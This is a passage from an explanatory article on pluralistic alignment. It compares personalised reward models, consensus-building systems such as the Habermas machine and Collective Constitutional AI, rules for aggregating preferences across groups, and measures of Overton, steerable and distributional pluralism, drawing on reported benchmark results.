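*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network, the encoder, to turn a few of a person's labels into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model receives z along with the request and the answer. People with similar preferences should get similar values of z, even though no one tells the encoder what groups exist.

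Because a few labels leave some doubt about what a person wants, the encoder gives a probability distribution over z instead of a single value. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z\mid \text{labels})\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's other choices. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution for this person, and p is a fixed distribution for someone about whom nothing is known. This penalty keeps q close to p unless the person's labels help predict their other choices.

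Natasha Jaques, one of the designers of variational preference learning, explained its purpose in GeekWire's *University of Washington researchers craft method of fine tuning AI chatbots* with the example of a chatbot that leaves out financial aid because it was tuned to richer college applicants. The example is much like Siththaranjan and colleagues' Pell Grant case. With the method, a poorer student would first compare a few pairs of answers, and the chatbot would adapt to those choices. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a user might answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey. This would help the student only if some of the questions reveal a difference between users that correlates with needing aid, and a comparison of two poems probably wouldn't.

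The encoder can help choose which questions to ask. In simulated control tasks, picking those expected to reveal the most about z gave the same performance with half as many questions.

The Bradley–Terry model fixes only the gaps between scores, and Poddar and colleagues also found in their experiments that some values of z produced scores on a much larger scale than others, which disrupted the later training. They replaced each score with the average probability that this person would prefer the answer to the alternatives, which is a Borda count for one person instead of a whole population.

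### Accuracy with simulated users

Many benchmarks in this field simulate users with rules. Poddar and colleagues adapted UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In the two-user version, one user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept only the comparisons on which they disagreed. A reward model that can't tell the users apart is therefore wrong about one of them on every comparison. The pooled model scored 47% and variational preference learning scored 76%, both with Llama2-7B as the base. The result shows that variational preference learning's encoder can identify a user from a few labels, but not how often real users disagree.

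Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, repeated the comparison with smaller base models and found almost no advantage for variational preference learning (50.2% against 49.9%). They also examined the most obvious way to personalise a reward model, putting the user's past choices in its prompt. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" marks on those choices, so that the prompt described a user with the opposite tastes, 86% of the model's correct predictions stayed the same.

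Their alternative, test-time training, changes some of the reward model's parameters for each user. For every past comparison, it adjusts a weight matrix W as follows:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\eta\,v\,(k^{+}-k^{-})^{\top}$$

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the size of the step. The adjustment raises the scores of later answers that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses the adjustment, and doing so changed 78% of the correct predictions. Wang and colleagues compared the method with eight others on three benchmarks with simulated users, and it was the most accurate on each.

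PersonalLLM, the third of those benchmarks, simulates each user by putting random weights on the scores of ten existing reward models. Lee and colleagues used it too, with 2,000 simulated users. When the users' tastes were most diverse, their own method scored 95.3%, while a pooled model scored 90.4% and beat all four earlier personalised methods they tried. These users fit the shared-component formula perfectly because the benchmark computes their preferences as a weighted sum of shared scores.

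| Benchmark | Users | Pooled reward model | Personalised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, two users (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated | 49.9% | 75.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four users (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated | 48.8% | 61.3% |
| PersonalLLM (Lee and colleagues) | Simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Reddit summaries (Lee and colleagues) | Real | 60.9% | 62.9% |
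| PRISM (Lee and colleagues) | Real | 60.1% | 61.8% |

The pooled model scores 49% on PersonalLLM in one paper and 90% in the other. Lee and colleagues paired each simulated user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and most of their users presumably agreed about such pairs. The gap between the papers is much larger than the gain from personalisation in either, so figures from different papers aren't comparable even when the benchmark has the same name.

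*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes users' questions and histories from an existing dataset, along with a list of points that each user wanted an answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Google's language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. The users never chose between the answers. Five annotators checked the pairs and rated how well each answer addressed the user's points, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to the answers that covered them and 1.5 to those that avoided them. They also rated the answers that avoided the points 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, so a reward model could often pick the right answer without knowing anything about the user.

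Gemini-3-Flash scored highest on the benchmark, at 75.9%. It had written the answers it judged, and it judged them without seeing the user's profile. The fairest comparison of pooled and personalised training is between models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter base. The model personalised with variational preference learning scored 67.3% on lifestyle questions, and the pooled model scored 57.5%. The personalised model also led on society and culture, by 67.0% to 60.9%, but was a point behind on arts and entertainment. An existing reward model of the same size, with no personalisation, did about as well as the personalised model on lifestyle and better on the other two subjects.

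### Accuracy with real people

Lee and colleagues found much smaller gains in their two tests with real annotators. The personalised reward was 2.0 points more accurate than the pooled model on 40 annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries. It was 1.7 points more accurate on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models, often about values, and rated the answers.

Some of that gain may come from differences in how the two models were trained rather than from adapting to individual users. Removing the term in the training objective that keeps the components distinct from one another cut accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below that of the pooled model.

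Eldagla and colleagues designed a more direct test. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$$

After training, they set every δ_u to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. On Community Alignment, a large dataset of real preferences from five countries, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the random variation between runs. The sample had 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each, and restricting it to the users with the most data made no difference. The shared part predicted choices about three points better than the existing reward model they had built on. They found no reliable benefit from the personal part on PRISM either.

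A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs by inserting artificial, opposite preferences for two groups into the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. This rules out strong differences of that kind in the original data, but the method could have missed weaker or more complicated ones. The researchers also kept the base model's representations of the answers fixed. If those representations leave out a quality that matters to some users, no set of weights can recover it.

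The same paper attributes some very high accuracies in earlier work to a formatting bug. LoRe's published code stored the chosen answers as plain text but the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could identify the rejected answer from its punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the base reward model. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their reported figures.

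On current evidence, personalised rewards work well when users differ in ways that suit the method, but they have not yet been shown to give real people more than a small benefit.

### New users, running costs and mixed memberships

All of these methods need labels from the person they are meant to serve. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to make do with fewer by adding a shared pool of unlabelled answers, but it still assumes that every user supplies some labels. Poor estimates of a person's preferences can make predictions worse. In Lee and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM, one earlier method correctly predicted 94% of choices for users in its training data but 81% for new users, while the pooled model predicted about 90% for both. Eldagla and colleagues found that adapting to a new user from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part of the model alone.

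The shared reward is therefore the safe default for a new user. But if the labels come mostly from a majority, the shared reward mostly reflects that majority's preferences, and a new user from a minority starts with the treatment that personalisation was supposed to replace.

Computing time depends heavily on the design. Lee and colleagues' encoder needs 0.6 milliseconds to estimate a person's weights once the base model has processed that person's labels. Methods that fit the weights by repeated adjustment need 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, this step would take ten minutes with the encoder and 23 to 32 hours with the other methods. Test-time training was six to ten times as fast as fine-tuning a reward model for each user. Fine-tuning separate language models also multiplies the work of safety testing, because one group's model may give a dangerous answer that another's does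 not.

Developers could spend the money on a larger pooled reward model instead. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) compared reward models of 1.3 billion to 7 billion parameters and found that larger ones performed better on mixed preferences. The conflicting preferences came from different datasets, such as comparisons of summaries and judgements of harmlessness, so the text often indicated which standard applied, which it cannot do when two users want opposite answers to the same request.

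People who belong to several groups are a problem for any design with one model per group. A Catholic trade unionist of 25 might fit three models, each trained on people who differ from her in other ways. Training a model for every combination becomes impractical, since five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with few annotators. Expectation-maximisation doesn't solve this, although it gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group. Those probabilities measure uncertainty about which single group is the right one, and with enough labels they normally approach 0 or 1, even for someone whose preferences lie between two groups.

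Shared components handle mixtures better, because a person can put half their weight on each of two components. But the basic formula uses the same weights for every request a person makes, and Zeng and colleagues point out that one person may want different answers in different situations. Ana might want a one-sentence recipe substitution but a full page on a drug's side effects. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to vary the weights by request or over time.

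## The case for one model trained on what people can agree on

An assistant can't adapt its answer to each person when many people read the same text, or when it has no information about who is asking. In either case, it needs a default answer that is acceptable to everyone.

Supporters of a shared model argue that people who prefer different answers can often still find one they all accept. They may all be willing to sign a carefully worded statement, accept the same principle, or accept the result of a procedure they consider fair. Labels that compare answer A with answer B don't show whether a third answer would satisfy both sides, so a developer who collects only those labels may overlook it.

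### Statements that a group can endorse

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions would support. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups, and gave them policy questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. The final system worked as follows:

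1. Four or five participants each wrote a short opinion.
2. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, received the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model estimated how far each participant would agree with each candidate, based on that participant's written opinion.
4. The system averaged the estimates across the group and selected the candidate with the highest average.
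5. The participants rated the selected statement for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

The researchers had fine-tuned Chinchilla on earlier statements that participants rated highly for quality, and had trained the reward model on their agreement ratings.

On about half the questions, at least one member of the group started on the opposite side from the others. In 41% of those cases, the system produced a statement that everyone in the group at least "somewhat" agreed with. Its statements also beat those of the same language model without fine-tuning in more than 70% of comparisons. Participants preferred the best of its statements to the best opinion written by another member 65% of the time, but this is a weaker test because the other members were not trying to write something the whole group could accept.

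Tessler, Bakker and others developed the system into the "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. In the new version, the reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements, and a ranked voting rule combines the predictions. The rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Participants then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system revises it.

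Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could earn a bonus for writing statements that their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

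In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply favour whatever they see last, the researchers gave separate groups some revisions that took account of the criticisms and some that did not. Participants ranked the first kind higher.

The groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions stayed as divided as before.

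Agreement of this kind could come from pressure on the minority to give in. To test this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that places a text on a scale between the two sides of a question. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms moved the text towards the minority. People's own views moved slightly towards the majority, which gained members in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority gained members in 20% to 26%.

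These results are good evidence that statements with broad support exist on many contested questions. They are weaker evidence that a single general-purpose assistant could satisfy people who disagree, because the system was given the opinions of the people its statements were meant to satisfy. An assistant answering a stranger doesn't have that information. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some group members' opinions, those members' agreement was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale.

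### Principles chosen by the public

People might find it easier to agree on general rules for a model than on its answers to particular questions. The AI company Anthropic already trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges and revises answers according to a written list of principles, called the constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write the list.

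The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants could propose principles and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

A program then sorted participants into groups by their voting patterns, and found two. The researchers scored each statement s by multiplying together the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

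$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. The cut-off for the constitution was about 0.72, which a statement reaches if 85% of each of two groups agree with it. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement. About 83% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so it is left out.

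*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI training, objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The product protects a large group from being outvoted, but only if the program identifies it as a group. If a tenth of one group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.9 and goes in.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The public's model also tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model might refuse.

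The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, also noted that nobody had investigated how far models trained on constitutions follow a specific principle. People may also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, two people can both want a model to be fair and disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is fair.

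OpenAI instead asked people about particular answers and used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests where the ideal behaviour was debatable. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system proposed changes to the Model Spec based on the rankings and participants' explanations, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes.

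Two participants who each agree with the Model Spec on 80% of items can still disagree with each other on up to 40% of them. OpenAI says it focused on preferences shared across the crowd, and that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

### Democratic fine-tuning

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, proposed a method that looks for agreement on the values behind people's opinions. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* gives a political reason for one shared model. If Republicans and Democrats each fine-tune their own, it argues, the models will compete to anger voters and undermine the other party. A model that sometimes goes against its user's wishes could prevent this, but the public would accept it only if people on all sides had helped shape it.

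The method has three stages:

1. A participant sees a contentious request and discusses with a chatbot what a model should consider when answering it. The chatbot writes the underlying value on a "values card", and the participant revises it until satisfied.
2. The participant reads cards from other people and selects the ones that it would be wise to consider for this request.
3. The participant judges whether another person's value is more comprehensive than their own, so that a model which considered the other value would no longer need to consider theirs.

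The judgements form a network called a moral graph. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Developers can count Alice's vote for Betty's value only, or pass it on to Carla's as well. Passing votes further along may lead to wiser values, but it moves the result further from what people voted for. The developers would then train a reward model to score answers by how well they reflect the winning values.

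The proposal includes no test results. It also depends heavily on the interviews in the first stage. If a participant expresses a value such as "white supremacy", the chatbot keeps asking questions until it finds a motive that others can relate to, such as "protecting my community". Even if people agree on the second phrase, a developer may learn little about what either side would accept in practice. The Institute says the method is unsuitable for disputes in which one side must lose.

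### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, counts people as approving of an answer to a contested question if they say it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he proposes that the best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side approve of, with the same percentage approving on every side. He calls this "maximum equal approval".

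Suppose a developer tests three answers about rent control on its supporters and its opponents:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% |
| 2 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 70% | 66% |

If supporters make up 70% of the public, answer 1 has the highest overall approval, 71.5%. It fails Stray's test because most opponents think it treats them unfairly. Only answer 2 gets exactly equal approval from both sides, but both approve of answer 3 more. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval "that all sides can reach simultaneously". By that description, answer 3 is best, because at least 66% of each side approves of it. This reading is more sensible, since requiring strict equality would give both sides an answer they approve of less.

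The size of each side doesn't affect the result. This protects minorities, but it makes the choice of what counts as a side very important. If 2% of the public hold a view and the developer treats them as a side, their approval matters as much as everyone else's. Stray accepts that the method won't always give an ideal result and recommends it as a default when nothing more specific is known.

### Average reward and the worst-off group

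When no answer pleases everyone, a developer needs a rule for weighing one group's gain against another's loss. The most familiar rules are to maximise the average reward or to maximise the worst-off group's reward (the max–min rule).

Suppose a majority of 70% and a minority of 30% give three answers these scores:

| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
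| A | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

The average for A is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5, so the average rule favours A. The max–min rule favours C, because neither group scores it below 3. The average rule would also favour C if the majority made up less than 60% of the population. Group sizes don't affect the max–min rule, which would favour C even if the minority were only 1% of the population.

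Both rules belong to a family of formulas that Bakker and colleagues used to combine the predicted agreement of n people:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here u_i is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people who agree least. When α is 0, the result is the average. The formula is undefined at α = 1, where the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest individual value, which gives the max–min rule.

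Bakker and colleagues compared several of these rules on their consensus statements and found no reliable difference in the average rating or the lowest rating. Statements selected by the average rule already did well with the people who agreed least. The choice of rule matters only when there is a trade-off between the average and lowest ratings among the available answers, as there is in the table.

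Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model with the max–min rule. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

where r_u is the reward model for group u and π is the language model in training. In each round, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward for the model's current answers, finds the group with the lowest, and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward.

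They tested it on three pairs of opposed preferences, including the earlier pair of simple and expert answers. GPT-4 was again the annotator and judge. Each cell below gives the fine-tuned model's win rate against the original model, first by the first group's standard and then by the second's. In the 10:1 column, the first group is the majority.

| Preferences | Max–min | Pooled, groups 1:1 | Pooled, groups 10:1 |
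|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert answers | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Max–min training raised the minority's figure by 10 to 15 points over pooled training at 10:1, without lowering the majority's. But according to the paper, the data for max–min training had an even split of users, so pooled training at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Max–min training was ahead in all six of those comparisons, but mostly by three points or less, and with 50 test requests, gaps that small could be due to chance.

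The same model also improved when judged by two opposite standards, which is odd. Fine-tuning may have made the answers better in ways both simulated groups liked, but that wouldn't help when a gain for one group is a loss for the other.

### Why comparisons can't identify the worst-off group

The max–min rule requires a developer to know which group is worst off, and comparisons between answers don't provide this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the gaps between a group's scores affect its choices. Adding 5 to all of the minority's scores in the earlier table leaves every predicted choice the same:

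| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score plus 5 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 3 |

The max–min rule now favours A instead of C, although nobody's preferences have changed. The average rule still favours A, because every average rose by 1.5 points.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turned this observation into a general result. They require a rule for combining groups' scores to rank the answers in the same order for every set of scores that fits the labels. Under mild conditions, they conclude, the rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the groups' scores plus a constant:

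$$f(r_1,\dots,r_n)=w_1r_1+\dots+w_nr_n+b$$

Strictly, a rule that always gives the same order as a weighted sum also qualifies. The result excludes the max–min rule and rules that multiply the groups' scores together. Shirali and colleagues recommend the average because any other weights would count some people more than others.

The result applies to scores inferred from comparisons alone. Extra information, such as whether annotators find an answer acceptable, can fix each group's zero point. Stray's percentages come from counting people, so nobody can add 5 to one side's figures, and comparing the lowest percentages is legitimate. Averaging scores is also a problem, because it assumes that a point of reward means the same for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently have larger gaps between their scores, so they count for more in the average.

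Ordinary pooled training doesn't maximise the average either. It ranks answers by Borda count, so an answer that beats every other one head to head can still lose, and the order of two answers can depend on a third. Voting theorists often consider it basic to fairness that neither happens. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two answers are nearly tied, and raising a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses their order, even with unlimited labels. The developer's choice of which answers to compare therefore decides the winner in this example.

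Anonymous labels can't reveal the average reward, but labels from every group on the same pair of answers can. If one person from each group compares A with C, the odds that they all choose A, rather than all choosing C, are

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

where Δ_u is group u's score for A minus its score for C. A developer can therefore recover the sum of the groups' rewards, and so the average with equal weight for each group, from the unanimous comparisons. In the original table, Δ is 2 for the majority and −3 for the minority. The sum is −1, so C wins 73% of the unanimous comparisons.

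The two people would agree only 16% of the time, though, and this method discards all the other labels. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method that trains the language model directly on the labels can use the discarded ones and still be guaranteed to find the right model. Fitting a separate reward model for each group would use all the labels, but it would again require separate training and storage.

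### Bland agreement

Critics of consensus object that people can often agree only on something that says very little. In one of Bakker and colleagues' examples, two participants were broadly content with current speed limits, and the third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model's statement mentioned the dissenter's view but called the current limits appropriate, and instead proposed stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel efficiency.

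Shirali and colleagues show how ordinary training can favour an answer that hardly anyone likes much. Their example has three equally common types of user: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, at 1.0 against 1.33 for each of the others, but pooled training ranks them first. The max–min rule would also choose them, because long and short summaries each give at least one type of user a reward of zero.

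Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can describe the range of opinions in the group, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree about the policy. This is a reasonable defence of a statement that reports a discussion, and setting out several views is one way for an assistant to avoid bland answers. But the defence is less convincing when a user asks for the strongest argument on one side.

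### Who chooses the rule, and who takes part

People who disagree about a policy may also disagree about how to settle it, especially if they can tell which rule favours their side. For example, someone in the minority in the earlier table has a reason to prefer the max–min rule. No procedure removes this problem, but developers still have to choose a rule. Pooled training already applies one, though most annotators and users don't know about it.

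*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the Habermas machine, argues that an explicit rule at least lets people see how the system weighs different perspectives and lets a developer give minorities more weight. The essay favours rankings over scores because people can gain influence over a score by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

Even a fair rule depends on who supplies the opinions. Huang and colleagues excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because pilot participants had produced poor data, and their recruitment company couldn't balance the sample by race. OpenAI's participants all had to read English. The essay on the Habermas machine also warns that a reward model may misread people who write in non-standard English, so they could take part without having an equal say.

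Better recruitment can correct some of this. Tessler and colleagues repeated their experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, and again found high support for the statements and less division afterwards. Participants also changed their views on several questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements had caused these changes, but the participants heard no expert evidence, and the machine couldn't check facts.

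Asylum seekers had no guaranteed place in that sample, although the policy affects them most. A company has the same problem on a larger scale when it trains a model on the views of 1,000 people and offers it to users worldwide. Huang and colleagues recommend that developers state which public they are consulting, so that others can see who is missing. Participants may also want to check how developers use their views, but OpenAI didn't ask its participants whether they approved of the final changes to the Model Spec.

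## The case for one model that presents or adopts many views

A shared model can give different people different answers. If its input includes a sentence about who is asking or which view to take, the same parameters can produce a case for the death penalty in one conversation and a case against it in the next. The model can also present both cases in a single answer.

Naming the annotator's group in the input avoids the averaging that affects a pooled reward model. In the earlier example with groups of 70% and 30%, it lets the reward model fit each group's preferences separately.

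When a prompt names a view to present, rather than a group, annotators with opposite opinions may well give the same label. For example, if a user asks for the best case for abolishing the death penalty, an annotator who supports the death penalty can still judge which of two answers makes that case better. Annotators have to judge whether an answer does what the user asked, not whether the death penalty should be abolished. The user or developer states what they want in words, whereas a personalised reward model has to infer what a person wants from their labels.

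### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three aims for such a model.

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

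A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully reflect a value, school of thought or group named in the input. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

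| Aim | What the model would say | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that sets out all three positions | Does the answer cover the views residents hold? |
| Steerable | When told to put access for people with limited mobility first, an answer that applies that priority throughout | Does the answer follow the instruction? |
| Distributional | "Expand broadly" in 50% of its answers, "expand with exemptions" in 30% and "keep current access" in 20% | Do the shares match those among residents? |

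The Overton test needs two measures:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\text{views that people hold and the answer gives}}{\text{views that people hold}}$$

$$\text{Validity}=\frac{\text{views that people hold and the answer gives}}{\text{views that the answer gives}}$$

Suppose the model's answer gives "expand broadly", "keep current access" and "ban private cars from the whole city", and no resident wants the last. The answer covers two of the residents' three views, and two of its own three views are valid, so it scores 2/3 for both coverage and validity. Adding views can never lower coverage, so a developer who measured only coverage would reward the model for padding its answers.

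For steerable pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model can respond to an instruction without following it faithfully. When the instruction names a group, they propose comparing the model's answers with that group's real answers, both with and without the instruction:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0,P_g)-D(P_{\text{steered}},P_g)$$

P_0 is the distribution of the model's answers without the instruction, P_steered is the distribution with it, P_g is the group's own distribution, and D measures distance. A positive result means the instruction brought the model closer to the group.

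Suppose 40% of older residents support expansion. The model's answers support it 60% of the time by default and 10% of the time when it is told to answer as an older resident. The instruction raises the total variation distance from 0.2 to 0.3, so Δ is −0.1. The model moved in the right direction but overshot, so its answers exaggerate how much older residents oppose expansion.

A single distance can also hide a failure of distributional pluralism. A model's total variation distance from the residents' answers is 0.2 whether it gives the three original answers 60%, 40% and 0% of the time or 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. But in the first case, it never gives the view that a fifth of residents hold. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for missing answers.

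### A perfect match that gets both groups backwards

A model can match a whole population exactly and still misrepresent everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with two groups of equal size, which could be residents with and without cars:

| | Residents who support expansion | Model's answers that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Without cars | 80% | 20% |
| With cars | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

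The model's distance from the whole population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. A developer who checked only the bottom row would find no error.

The errors cancel completely because the groups are the same size. If people without cars made up 70% of residents, 62% of all residents would support expansion, but only 38% of the model's answers would. The overall distance would be 0.24, which reveals a problem but understates the error for each group. Wu and Bodhwani present their example as a mathematical possibility and don't claim that any real model behaves this way.

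Checking each group separately requires enough people in each. If a group's 50 respondents split evenly on a question, the margin of error on the share giving each answer is about 14 percentage points either way, so a developer can't tell a modest error from chance.

### Prompts, system instructions and community models

The simplest way to steer a model is to state the view in the request. A developer can also put it in the system instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so the view can change from one conversation to the next.

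*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system that combines a main model with several small "community models". Feng and colleagues made six of these by training adapters for a model with 7 billion parameters. Each adapter learned from a different collection of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news or social media. When a request arrives, every community model writes a comment on it, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

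- For Overton pluralism, it reads all the comments and combines them into one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the view or group in the request, and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each possible answer. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

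The system needs only the main model's answers and probabilities, so developers can use it with a model whose parameters they can't access.

Feng and colleagues compared the system with the main model alone and with the main model plus an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. These are their results with ChatGPT as the main model:

| Test | ChatGPT alone | With the instruction | With community models |
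|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a named value supports or opposes an action, or could do either (accuracy) | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Predicting a named American group's most common survey answer (accuracy) | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Matching the spread of survey answers in different countries (distance, lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The instruction improved results on two of the three tests and worsened them on the third. It also tended to produce formulaic answers that presented one side, then the other, then a conclusion.

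The community models helped on all three tests and improved Overton coverage, though it remained low. With ChatGPT as the main model, the answers reflected about 29% of the values a reference dataset listed for each situation. Adding community models for the cultures of different continents raised this to 38%.

The design lets a developer add a model for a missing community without retraining anything else. Adding an Asian or an African community model brought the system's answers 5% to 7% closer to survey answers from countries on that continent, without worsening results for other countries.

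The main model still determines what the user reads. On average, the final answer reflected only 51% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences came from none of them. The system also runs seven models for each request, though Feng and colleagues argue that this adds relatively little computation when the main model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

The weights for distributional pluralism are harder to justify. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, the effect of equal weights depends on how the developer divides the communities. If three models represent the left, centre and right, each has a third of the weight. Splitting the left's model into two, one for news and one for social media, would raise the left's share to half even if public opinion stayed the same. Weights based on population shares are valid only if the communities divide up that population, and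 readers of left-leaning news are not the same people as registered Democrats.

A developer could instead train a single model to present several views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) do this with a small model in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback and no community models.

### Does preference training narrow the range of answers?

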